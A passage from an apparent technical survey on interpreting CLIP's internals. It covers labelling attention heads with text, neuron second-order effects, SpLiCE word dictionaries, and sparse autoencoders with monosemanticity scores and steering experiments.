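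1. Embed a large pool of sentences, and keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the space spanned by the head's vectors.
2. For each sentence, take the dot product with each of the head's vectors, and calculate how much these numbers vary from photo to photo.
3. Choose the sentence with the largest variance.
4. Remove the chosen direction from the head's vectors and from all the other sentences.
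5. Go back to step 2 until the list is long enough.

Step 4 keeps the list from filling up with synonyms. Suppose a head's output has a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and the pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.98, 0.20) and "round" at (0, 1). The output's variances along these directions are 4, 3.88 and 1, so the algorithm picks "red" first. Without step 4, it would pick "crimson" next. Step 4 removes the part of "crimson" that overlaps with "red", which leaves (0, 0.20) and a variance of 0.04, so the algorithm picks "round" second.

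TextSpan's later labels are harder to interpret because the algorithm first removes from each sentence everything it shares with the labels already chosen. For one head, TextSpan returned "A photo of a woman" first and "A photo of a man" second. The second label stands only for what remained of that sentence after the first was removed, so it doesn't mean that the head detects men. The modality gap also makes the size of a similarity between an image part and a sentence hard to interpret, though using variances removes any constant on the image side.

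The pool held 3,498 general image descriptions written by ChatGPT. After seeing the first results, the researchers asked it for more sentences on the topics they had found, such as colours and letters. The extra sentences help to describe a colour head precisely, but they also make it easier for a head's top five sentences to all be about colour.

To test the labels, the researchers kept only the part of each head's contribution that could be built from 60 of its sentences, and replaced everything else in the network with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the intact model, and it was lower when the pool consisted of common English words or random vectors instead of sentences. So 60 sentences per head preserve nearly all the information that CLIP uses to classify ImageNet photos. The test doesn't show whether a head's top five sentences summarize it well.

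| Apparent role | Some of the head's top five sentences |
|---|---|
| Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Texture | "Artwork with woven basket design", "Image with houndstooth patterns" |
| Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "The number fifteen" |
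| Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| Place in the world | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Unclear | "Photo with grainy, old film effect", "Serene beach sunset", "An image of the number 10" |

Roles and heads don't match one to one. At least four of the 64 heads have only colours or tones in their top five descriptions, and many others have lists like the one in the last row. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these other heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right description, or that some heads have a clear role only in combination with others.

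A check that doesn't use text supports some of the heads' roles. The researchers compared photos using only one head's contribution and retrieved the most similar ones. For one example photo, the colour head returned pictures of black-and-white objects, and the counting head returned pictures with two objects.

### Removing a misleading cue and outlining objects

If a head's label is right, removing the head should have a predictable effect. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP tends to rely on the background, so it often mistakes a landbird over water for a waterbird. They manually selected all the heads whose sentences were about places and replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. For ViT-L/14, accuracy changed as follows:

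| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.1% → 92.1% | 66.2% → 77.8% |
| Landbirds | 47.7% → 72.9% | 94.8% → 94.9% |

The two misleading combinations improved a lot and the other two hardly changed, as expected if these heads carry information about the background. Replacing ten random heads instead raised the accuracy for the worst group to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. In the smaller ViT-B/16, replacing the place heads raised it from 45.6% to 57.5%, and replacing random heads raised it to 52.3%, so more than half of the improvement there didn't require choosing heads with the right labels. In the largest model, replacing the place heads raised it only from 37.2% to 43.3%, but replacing random heads didn't help.

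The same sum can also be split by patch. The dot product of each patch's contribution with "An image of a dog" shows how much the patch adds to the match, and marking the patches above a threshold outlines the dog. Although CLIP was not trained to locate objects, this method assigned 75.2% of pixels correctly to object or background on 4,276 ImageNet photos with hand-drawn outlines, compared with 70.3% for the best of six other methods that explain a model's output with heat maps.

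### Effects that pass through later layers

The decomposition leaves out most of the network's neurons. The MLPs contain far more neurons than there are attention heads, and their direct contributions are close to constant. Turning neurons off reveals little, because many of them encode the same concept and other parts of the network make up for the loss. In a sequel, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, followed a longer path. A neuron writes a vector into a patch, a head in a later layer reads the patch, and that head passes the vector on to the class token. The total over all such paths is the neuron's second-order effect:

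$$
\phi_n=\sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h,i}\big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\big(P\,W^{l',h}\,w_n\big)
$$

The neuron is in layer *l*, $p_i$ is its activation at patch *i*, and $w_n$ is the vector it writes when active. Only the first bracket depends on the photo. For each later head, the second bracket is a fixed direction in the shared space that can be labeled with text.

In the 12-layer ViT-B/32, the neurons with the largest second-order effects are in layers 8 to 10, just before the layers with the most important heads. Each neuron matters for less than 2% of photos. Every later head has its own direction, but replacing all of a layer's second-order effects with one direction per neuron, with a strength that depends on the photo, hardly changed ImageNet accuracy.

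The researchers compared this with the ordinary way of turning neurons off, which fixes their activations at their averages. Accuracy was 52.3% when they did this to all the neurons in layer 9, and 29.6% when they averaged out only the second-order effects. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for the missing neurons. The second-order effects therefore show what the neurons normally contribute, but overstate how much accuracy would drop if someone removed them.

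The researchers described each neuron by approximating its direction as a weighted sum of a small set of text embeddings. They chose the texts from up to 30,000 common words or about 28,000 image descriptions, and with 128 texts per neuron, accuracy was close to the original. The descriptions often combine unrelated things. For example, one neuron's top words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the photos that activated it showed both cars and boats.

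These combinations predict mistakes. If a neuron that counts as evidence for "deer" also responds to an unrelated object, adding that object to a picture of a dog may make CLIP classify the dog as a deer. A language model wrote scenes containing such objects, and an image generator drew them. CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when the objects came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, the rate was between 5.3 and 8 in 100, usually above the alternatives but still low.

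The second-order formula treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses neurons that influence a later head's attention weights. It also ignores how neurons affect one another. For the ResNet versions of CLIP, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) further splits each neuron's contribution by the attention head it passes through at the end of the network. One neuron on its own matched "wings", "butterfly" and "kite", while one of its pairings with a head was the best match for "butterfly" among all pairs. Many neuron-head pairs still have several meanings.

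### Later tests of the head labels

*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) tested the head labels on a larger scale by applying TextSpan to six CLIP models from different sources. ChatGPT proposed one concept for each head's top five sentences, and three language models judged whether each sentence fitted it. A head's score, from 0 to 5, is the number of sentences that all three accepted. One head, whose sentences included "Playful siblings" and "A photo of a young person", scored 5 for "people". Another was labelled "professions", although some of its sentences were about Italian pizzerias, a motor race and a leg, and it scored 1 at most. One of the researchers checked 100 sentences by hand and largely agreed with the language models.

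Madasu and colleagues next switched off the consistent heads (those with a score of 5) and, separately, the inconsistent ones (a score of 0 or 1). In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes) fell from 68.2% to 51.7% without the consistent heads and to 65.4% without the inconsistent ones. All six models lost more accuracy without the consistent heads on both CIFAR-100 and photos of food. On CIFAR-10, three of the six lost more without the inconsistent heads, although the paper describes the pattern as the same there. One of the three, a LAION-trained ViT-B/16, fell from 82.8% to 78.9% without the consistent heads and to 75.4% without the inconsistent ones. In another comparison, switching off the same number of random heads did much less harm than switching off the consistent ones, though the difference was smaller in larger models.

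A head can therefore have five sentences that fit together and still not matter much, while some heads without a nameable role matter a lot. The score also depends on which sentences are in the pool, since a pool with many colours makes it easy for a colour head to reach 5. Tasks that need one particular kind of information give better evidence for the labels. Without the consistent heads, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 identified the country of a photo 23.2% of the time instead of 31.9%, while its accuracy on food fell only from 93.1% to 90.8%.

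The finding that some heads read letters has held up fairly well. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that Basile and colleagues also found such heads in the late layers, though it describes the behaviour of individual heads as underexplored.

### Labelling other networks with CLIP

Since CLIP can score any picture against any phrase, researchers also use it to label networks that have no text encoder. CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, labels single neurons. It records how strongly a neuron responds to each photo in a collection and uses CLIP to score each photo against each word in a list. The neuron gets the word whose scores follow its activations most closely. If a neuron's activations for three photos are 9, 8 and 0, and CLIP scores them 0.30, 0.29 and 0.18 for "stripes" but 0.31, 0.17 and 0.16 for "zebra", the better label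 is "stripes".

Concept bottleneck models make a classifier's decisions readable by scoring an image for named concepts, such as "has wings" or "has stripes", and then predicting the class from these scores with a linear classifier. Training such a model normally requires people to label the concepts on thousands of photos. CLIP can instead produce the scores by comparing each image with a list of phrases.

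Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the head decomposition to five other transformers. Their program works backwards through a model's calculations and splits its output into the contributions $c_i$ of its parts. Then it learns one linear map $f_i$ for each part, chosen so that the mapped contributions add up to roughly CLIP's embedding of the same photo, $x_{\text{CLIP}}$. The maps minimise

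$$
1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,x_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)+\lambda\sum_i\big\lVert f_i^{\top}f_i-I\big\rVert_F
$$

averaged over photos. The second term keeps each map close to a rotation, so that a part which mainly carries shape information doesn't appear to carry mainly texture after the mapping. TextSpan can then label the mapped parts.

Several parts of these networks usually encode the same property. In Swin and MaxViT, the two largest models, no single part responds strongly to any one property, but several parts together do. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore score every part for every property instead of assigning each part a role. The score is the correlation between the part's contribution and the whole embedding, within the directions defined by phrases such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern".

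All these methods treat CLIP's judgement as correct, so they inherit the mistakes described above. If a photo collection contains signs and packaging, CLIP scores the photos partly by the words printed on them. If another network has a neuron that responds to landbirds over water, CLIP-Dissect may label it "waterbird", because ViT-L/14 recognised fewer than half of such birds as landbirds. A concept bottleneck model that takes its "waterbird" score from CLIP has the same problem, and the readable label makes it harder to notice. CLIP may also be unable to label properties that its training captions rarely mention, since its embeddings may not contain them.

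Testing a label against CLIP doesn't reveal mistakes that CLIP makes consistently. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their ranking of parts for each property with a second ranking, based on how closely each part's match with a phrase follows CLIP's own match with it. The rank correlations, where 1 means identical order, ranged from 0.68 to 0.85. But the second ranking also comes from CLIP, so a consistent mistake would appear in both.

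Another comparison doesn't rely on CLIP. DeiT, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet photos, has a weight vector for each of the 1,000 classes, and TextSpan can use these vectors in place of sentences to give each part ten class names. Labels obtained through CLIP matched 18.5% of these names exactly, compared with 8% when all the parts shared a single map. Ten random names would match about 1%, so the mapping clearly preserves some information, but most of the names differ. Some of the mismatches are close, such as a different item of furniture.

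Experiments that change the network are another independent test, because the dataset supplies the correct answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues used their scores to find ten parts in each model that were sensitive to location but not to birds, and replaced those parts' contributions with averages. This raised accuracy for the worst-performing group in their own version of Waterbirds in every model.

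| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% | 74.4% |
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% |

For these models, the label "location" is accurate enough to predict what happens when the parts are removed. The test would be stronger if it also removed random parts for comparison, since doing so produced a good share of the improvement in the smallest CLIP model that Gandelsman and colleagues tried.

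## Splitting an embedding into a short list of concepts

TextSpan and its successors label parts of the image encoder, but most people who use CLIP or CLAP work only with the final embedding. The linear representation hypothesis suggests that they could rewrite this embedding as a short list of weighted concepts, such as 0.6 "car", 0.3 "red" and 0.2 "street".

Researchers call a large set of candidate directions a dictionary, and each direction an atom. The sparse code of an embedding is a short list of atoms, each with a strength, that together approximately rebuild the embedding. An atom is monosemantic if it has one meaning, unlike the polysemantic CLIP neuron that responds to both actors and velociraptors.

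If a 512-dimensional space had only 512 atoms, all in independent directions, each embedding would have exactly one code, and solving a system of linear equations would find it. But people have names for far more than 512 things, and with more atoms than dimensions, an embedding can have infinitely many codes. Suppose a two-dimensional space has atoms for "dog" at (1, 0), "grass" at (0, 1) and "park" at (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (0.6, 0.8) can be written as 1 "park", as 0.6 "dog" plus 0.8 "grass", or as 0.3 "dog" plus 0.4 "grass" plus 0.5 "park". The embedding's dot products with the three atoms don't determine which code to use, because they are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, as if all three concepts were present.

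The usual solution is to prefer the shortest code, which here is "park". This assumes that each input contains few concepts, and it can give the wrong answer, since a photo of a dog on somebody's lawn would also get the code "park". Finding the shortest code also takes a lot of computation. There are about 10³⁵ ways to choose ten atoms from 15,000, so practical methods only approximate it.

### A dictionary made of words

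*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP's text embeddings of common words as the atoms of its dictionary, so every atom has a name from the start and the dictionary needs no training.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an image embedding is exactly a sparse sum of word embeddings under five conditions. First, each image contains few concepts. Second, the embedding depends only on those concepts, not on things like lighting or camera angle. Third, the embedding is linear in the concepts. Fourth, an image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding. Fifth, the direction of a concept in text is the embedding of its word. They don't claim that CLIP meets these conditions exactly, and the modality gap clearly violates the fourth.

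The SpLiCE paper tests linearity by pasting one photo into the top left quarter of a blank image and another into the bottom right, then finding the weighted sum of the two photos' embeddings closest to the embedding of the combined image. The average weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, near the 0.5 expected from plain averaging. The sum had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the true embedding, and the same test on two joined captions gave 0.88. A similarity of 0.76 is an angle of about 40 degrees, so the fit is loose, and some of the similarity would be there for any photos because all image embeddings lie in the same region. The test also combines whole pictures, while SpLiCE needs "red" and "car" to add up within one object.

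The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs. Bhalla and colleagues removed near-duplicates, so that no two entries have a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also removed phrases whose embedding is almost the average of their two words' embeddings, since the single words already cover them.

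Before fitting, SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average word embedding from every word embedding, then scales the results back to length 1. The average similarity is then about zero within each modality and between the two. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image embedding to see what the subtraction removes, and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which fit photos in general. Sharma and Saxena's tests showed that centring doesn't make the modalities coincide, though.

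Let *z* be the centred image embedding, and let the columns of the matrix *C* be the centred word embeddings. SpLiCE looks for the list of strengths *w* that minimises

$$
\lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_k w_k,\qquad w_k\ge 0
$$

The first term is the error of the rebuilt embedding. The second penalizes each unit of strength, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list. Suppose "dog" were the only word and had a similarity of 0.40 with the photo. With $\lambda$ = 0.25, its best strength would be 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, and a word with a similarity below 0.25 would get 0. Suppose the vocabulary also had "puppy", with a similarity of 0.35 to the photo and 0.8 to "dog". Alone, "puppy" would get 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. But "dog" already accounts for 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 of the similarity between "puppy" and the photo. The remaining 0.23 is below 0.25, so "puppy" gets 0. With $\lambda$ around 0.2 to 0.3,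 most photos end up with 5 to 20 concepts.

SpLiCE rules out negative strengths because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Antonyms also don't point in opposite directions in CLIP. Over 71 pairs, their average cosine similarity was 0.72, or 0.14 after centring. The similarity between a word and the same word with "not" in front was 0.87, or 0.61 after centring. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative strengths, the rebuilt embeddings came slightly closer to the originals, but the concepts matched human captions less well.

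To measure what information each code preserves, they rebuilt each photo's embedding from its code and used the rebuilt embedding for zero-shot classification. The codes in this table have 20 to 35 concepts, and the model is an openly trained ViT-B/32.

| Dataset | CLIP embedding | Rebuilt by SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 (photos in ten classes) | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% |
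| VOC2007 (objects) | 92% | 83% |

The rebuilt embeddings are much less faithful than these accuracies suggest. Their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than with a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is because CLIP also encodes "non-semantic" properties of a photo, which a dictionary of words should ignore. But zero-shot classification compares photos only with text embeddings, and atoms made from text embeddings keep what this comparison uses. We therefore can't tell from zero-shot accuracy whether the missing part is noise or visual information that has no common word. Classifiers fitted on labelled photos beat zero-shot ones on most datasets, so at least some of what text misses is useful.

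A fixed vocabulary has other limits. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as "red-breasted merganser", that one or two common words don't identify. Accuracy on ImageNet rose clearly once Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary. Sometimes the available words are enough, as when the method described curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". A list of words also omits how the things in a picture relate to each other, and it can include concepts that aren't in the picture. "Doll" was among the top seven concepts for ImageNet's photos of kimonos, though all the photos show real people.

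The lists can still reveal patterns in a collection of photos. In CIFAR-100, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing words for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers checked the 600 photos of women by hand and found that at least 70 showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

### A dictionary learned from embeddings

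The alternative is to let a network find the atoms and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary by compressing embeddings into sparse codes and rebuilding them. In the form that Kaushik and colleagues use, it computes

$$
z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_0)+b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_0
$$

1. It subtracts a learned vector $b_0$ from the embedding *x*, much as SpLiCE subtracts the average.
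2. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each atom. The dot product with that row, plus a learned number from *b*, is the atom's score.
3. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and TopK keeps the *K* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result is the sparse code *z*.
4. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms. The autoencoder multiplies each by its strength, adds them up and adds $b_0$ back, which gives the rebuilt embedding $\hat x$.

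Training adjusts both matrices and both vectors to reduce the error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. This objective doesn't include any words or concepts. The hope is that if only a few atoms may be active at once, the atoms that reconstruct the embeddings of many photos with the least error will represent things the photos contain.

SpLiCE fits all the atoms jointly to each photo, solving a new problem every time. An SAE computes the code in one pass, so its encoder has its own learned weights, which have to correct for overlaps between atoms. In the park example, an encoder that used the atoms themselves as its rows would give "dog", "grass" and "park" scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With *K* = 1 it would choose "park" and rebuild the embedding perfectly. With *K* = 2 it would add 0.8 "grass" and get (0.6, 1.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8).

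Older SAEs have no TopK step and instead add a penalty on the strengths to the loss, as SpLiCE does. This penalty causes shrinkage, as in the "dog" example, where it reduced a strength of 0.40 to 0.15. TopK avoids shrinkage but allows the same number of atoms for a photo of a blank wall as for one of a street market. The BatchTopK variant keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of photos, so busy photos can use more atoms than plain ones.

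SAEs trained on images and captions together tend to learn separate atoms for the two modalities, a problem the next section covers. The SAEs in the two 2025 studies described below were trained mostly on images.

### Measuring whether an atom has one meaning

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on ImageNet photos, using the final embedding of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and the class token in four of its layers. The dictionaries had between 1 and 64 times as many atoms as the input had dimensions, and about 20 atoms were active per photo. To score the atoms, they devised a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the photos are that activate an atom:

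$$
\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\ne m}a_n a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\ne m}a_n a_m}
$$

Here $a_n$ is the atom's activation for photo *n*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of photos *n* and *m* according to a separate image encoder. Pach and colleagues mostly used DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. (The formula printed in their paper divides by the number of pairs instead. That would put every rarely active atom near 0 and couldn't produce the scores of 1.00 that they report, so I take the score to be the weighted average they describe in words.)

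Suppose an atom has activations of 1 and 0.8 for two photos of parrots and 0.1 for a photo of a ruler. The parrot photos have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler photo. The score is 0.75. If the activation for the ruler photo were 0.9, the score would be 0.36.

Scored with DINOv2, CLIP's original neurons averaged 0.0135 at every layer. Atoms for the final embedding averaged 0.12 to 0.23, and the best atoms in the widest dictionaries reached 1.00. Even in an SAE with no more atoms than CLIP has dimensions, about 90% of the atoms scored higher than the original neurons.

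The best scores are a poor guide to the typical atom. An atom active only for close-up photos of koalas scores about 0.9, so an average of 0.23 means that most atoms are active for fairly mixed photos. A score of exactly 1.00 may come from an atom that is active for only two almost identical photos. The baseline, CLIP's original neurons, is also weak. These neurons are almost never zero, so after rescaling nearly every photo counts, and the score is close to the average similarity of random photos. When a CLIP encoder measures the similarity, the original neurons score 0.48, almost the same as the 0.47 that Liang and colleagues measured between random photos. The baseline therefore does not capture the clear meanings that Goh and colleagues found in the strongest activations of CLIP's neurons.

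Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. They showed 71 online workers the 16 photos that most activated each of two neurons or atoms, and asked which set was more similar and focused on one thing. Three people answered each of the 1,000 questions, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the pair's scores differed by less than 0.1, and more than 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. But the participants judged only the strongest activations. Weaker activations are more common and can be very different, as they were for the CLIP neuron for African countries.

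With fewer active atoms, the score rises but the rebuilt embedding gets worse. The table shows results for nested dictionaries, described below, on the final embedding.

| Active atoms per photo | Variance explained | Average monosemanticity | Best atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

With one atom per photo, the SAE does little more than sort photos into groups. These groups are the most monosemantic of all, but they explain less than a third of the variance in the embeddings. A monosemanticity score therefore means little without the reconstruction error.

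The atoms seldom duplicate each other. Pach and colleagues took the 16 photos that most strongly activated each of 12,288 atoms and compared them for every pair of atoms. Of about 75 million pairs, only 20 shared 11 or more photos.

### Nested dictionaries

Suppose a dictionary has one atom for "dog" and another for what distinguishes poodles from other dogs. A photo of a poodle then needs both atoms. Training can shorten the list by building the "dog" direction into the poodle atom. The "dog" atom is then inactive for poodles and comes to mean "dog, but not poodle". Researchers call this feature absorption. It makes general atoms unreliable, because the "dog" atom can be inactive even when the photo shows a dog.

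*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) demonstrates this on artificial data in which some features are special cases of others. In an ordinary SAE, the atom for the general feature was inactive whenever one of its special cases was present. The paper proposes a nested dictionary, named after Russian dolls, as a remedy. The SAE must rebuild the embedding several times, first from a small group of atoms, then from a larger group that contains the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. The first group has to rebuild poodle embeddings without the later atoms, so it can't leave poodles to one of them.

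In tests by Pach and colleagues with four times as many atoms as dimensions, nesting raised the average monosemanticity for the final embedding from 0.19 to 0.23 and lowered the explained variance from 77.1% to 74.1%. They also trained a nested SAE on photos of plants and animals, with group sizes that matched the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. Atoms in later groups tended to be active for more closely related species, but the effect was small. On a scale where higher means more closely related, the groups averaged 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06, with the first two in the wrong order.

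In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) train an SAE to rebuild each embedding from its 64 strongest atoms, then from its 128 strongest, and so on up to all of them. This nests the code rather than the dictionary, because each set of atoms contains the smaller ones. Training reduces the sum of the reconstruction errors, weighted equally in one version and more heavily for the short codes in the other. They trained on about three million captioned web images and tested on ImageNet, using a ViT-L/14 and 6,144 atoms.

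| Sparse autoencoder | Variance not explained | Same predicted class | Dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, *K* = 64 | 17.2% | 93.0% | 335 |
| TopK, *K* = 256 | 1.1% | 98.7% | 296 |
| Price on strengths | 0.4% | 99.4% | 0 |
| Nested, more weight on short codes | 0.7% | 98.7% | 4 |
| Nested, equal weights | 0.2% | 99.5% | 22 |

The third column shows how often an ImageNet classifier gives the same answer for the rebuilt embedding as for the original. About 5% of the atoms in the TopK versions were dead, meaning they were never active for any training photo.

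The nested versions rebuild the embeddings very well, but their codes are long. In the version that favours short codes, 82.9% of the atoms are inactive for an average photo, but the remaining 1,050 or so are too many to read and outnumber the 768 numbers in the embedding. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the many weak activations to the need to rebuild the embedding exactly, and suspect that these activations carry little meaning. When a user keeps only the strongest atoms, the nested versions do better than the others over a wide range of list lengths, but a TopK SAE trained with *K* = 32 is slightly better for the shortest lists.

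### Naming the atoms

Atoms lie in the same space as the text embeddings, so the simplest way to name an atom is to find the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with it. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this with single words from SpLiCE's vocabulary. Some atom is always closest to a given word, even when the fit is poor, so they accepted a name only if its similarity was above 0.42 and at least twice that of the second-best match, and they allowed each atom only one name.

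Of the 6,144 atoms in the nested SAE that favours short codes, 140 (2.3%) passed. One of them is "smile", with a similarity of 0.59, and the photos and captions that activate it most are about smiling. The TopK version with *K* = 64 had 238 named atoms, and one version with a low penalty on activation strengths had only 8. When the nested SAE's dictionary was made four times as large, the number of named atoms fell from 140 to 121.

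The low numbers partly reflect the test. The vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a good atom for blue could fail the condition on the second-best match. The threshold of 0.42 also depends on whether the word embeddings are centred by subtracting the vector $b_0$. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted it, as the original method does, the highest similarities were only about 0.15 to 0.2. They chose not to subtract it, which raised the similarities but kept almost the same order. A similarity of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that an atom and a word are half the same, and thresholds from different studies are not comparable.

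The other 98% of the atoms may stand for something that no single common word describes, for a mixture of things, or for nothing in particular. An atom's nearest word isn't enough to tell which.

A name is also less useful if the atom appears in only one training run. Dhimoïla and colleagues noted that SAEs often learn noticeably different dictionaries when only the random starting values change. One test is to train two SAEs with different starting values, match each atom with its closest counterpart in the other dictionary, and count how many pairs point in almost the same direction. Monosemanticity scores don't reveal the problem, because two dictionaries can both have clean atoms and still contain different ones. SpLiCE avoids it because its dictionary is fixed and its fit doesn't depend on a random start.

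### Changing an atom

If an atom's name is right, changing its strength should change the model's behaviour as the name predicts and leave other behaviour unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on photos of faces by setting "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in the SpLiCE codes. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 88% to 69% for detecting glasses, but only from 97% to 96% for telling men from women. The edit affected gender more in classifiers fitted on the codes, whose accuracy fell from 88% to 59% for glasses and from 89% to 85% for gender. The small change for gender is more informative than the drop for glasses, since many crude edits would make glasses harder to detect.

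They also repeated the experiment with birds on misleading backgrounds. Removing "bamboo", "forest" and similar concepts raised a classifier's accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 60% and lowered its accuracy for landbirds on land by one point.

Zaigrajew and colleagues strengthened atoms instead. They trained a classifier to predict gender from CLIP embeddings of faces, then raised single atoms for one woman's photo. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" pushed the prediction toward male, and raising "blonde" pushed it toward female. They also raised the "germany" atom in a photo of an Irish police car from 0.3 to 20 and then to 30, and a German police car became the second most similar photo. Strengths that high are far outside the normal range, as they found only 21 cases above 15 for this SAE in the 50,000 photos of the ImageNet validation set.

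Steering means changing an atom to control a model's output. Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA, a language model that receives pictures through a CLIP image encoder. They trained an SAE on the vectors for individual image patches in layer 22 and inserted it between the encoder and the language model. Then they set one atom to a fixed value in every patch. Given a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem, LLaVA wrote a poem about pencils when the "pencil" atom was set to a high value. With negative values for the "knife" atom, LLaVA left the knives out of its description of a cutting board but still mentioned the strawberries.

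For a systematic test, they asked LLaVA to describe the image in exactly one word, then used CLIP to measure the similarity between that word and the photos that most activated the steered atom. On this measure, a correct class name scores 0.283 and a random one 0.185. Steering raised the score from 0.212 to 0.259 with the white picture and 1,000 different atoms, and from 0.211 to 0.263 with 1,000 real photos and ten atoms. In both cases, the score moved from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way from random to correct. Because CLIP scores the answers and is also the model under study, the test has the same problem as labelling other networks with CLIP.

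*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on each layer of CLIP's vision transformer and systematically evaluated how well these can steer the model. Inserting an SAE can lower accuracy even before anyone changes an atom, because the rest of the network receives an imperfect copy of the layer's activations. With one of Joseph and colleagues' SAEs at layer 11 of a ViT-B/32, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.8% to 67.5%. Average accuracy over six datasets with finer categories, such as flowers and aircraft, fell from 71.1% to 69.5%.

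### Training the sparsity in

Qin and colleagues make CLIP's own embedding sparse during training, so there is no decoder and no reconstruction error. They lengthen the final projection's output from 768 numbers to 55,296 and add a ReLU after it, which sets negative numbers to zero. They still train with the contrastive loss. Each of the 55,296 positions serves as an atom.

Banning negative numbers makes embeddings sparse. Every term in the dot product of two such embeddings is zero or positive, so their similarity can be 0 only if no position is non-zero in both. The encoders therefore have to use different positions for a photo and the wrong captions to push them apart. Qin and colleagues cite a proof by Wang and colleagues that contrastive learning with this constraint is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method for splitting a table into additive parts.

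The constraint also rules out many of the rotations that make the axes of ordinary CLIP arbitrary. For example, rotating the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). All similarities stay the same, but the second vector has a negative number, which ReLU can't output.

Small experiments with 15 million image-text pairs showed that ReLU and a longer output are both necessary. Accuracy fell with ReLU alone, while a longer output alone didn't improve accuracy and left every position active. Adding a penalty on the activation strengths, or a TopK rule, made the embeddings sparse from the start of training and gave much lower accuracy than ReLU, which lets sparsity develop gradually.

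Lowering the cap on the scale *s* also left fewer active positions, though accuracy dropped substantially at a cap of 20. Qin and colleagues have no full explanation for the effect on sparsity. One possible reason is that a smaller scale requires larger differences in cosine similarity to express the same probabilities. Since similarities can't fall below 0, the encoders have to bring those of mismatched pairs close to 0, which leaves fewer positions that can be active in both embeddings of a mismatched pair.

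They then trained two ViT-L/14 models on 2.2 billion pairs, with caps of 50 and 40, and compared them with an ordinary CLIP model.

| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse, cap 50 | Sparse, cap 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active positions | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet zero-shot accuracy | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
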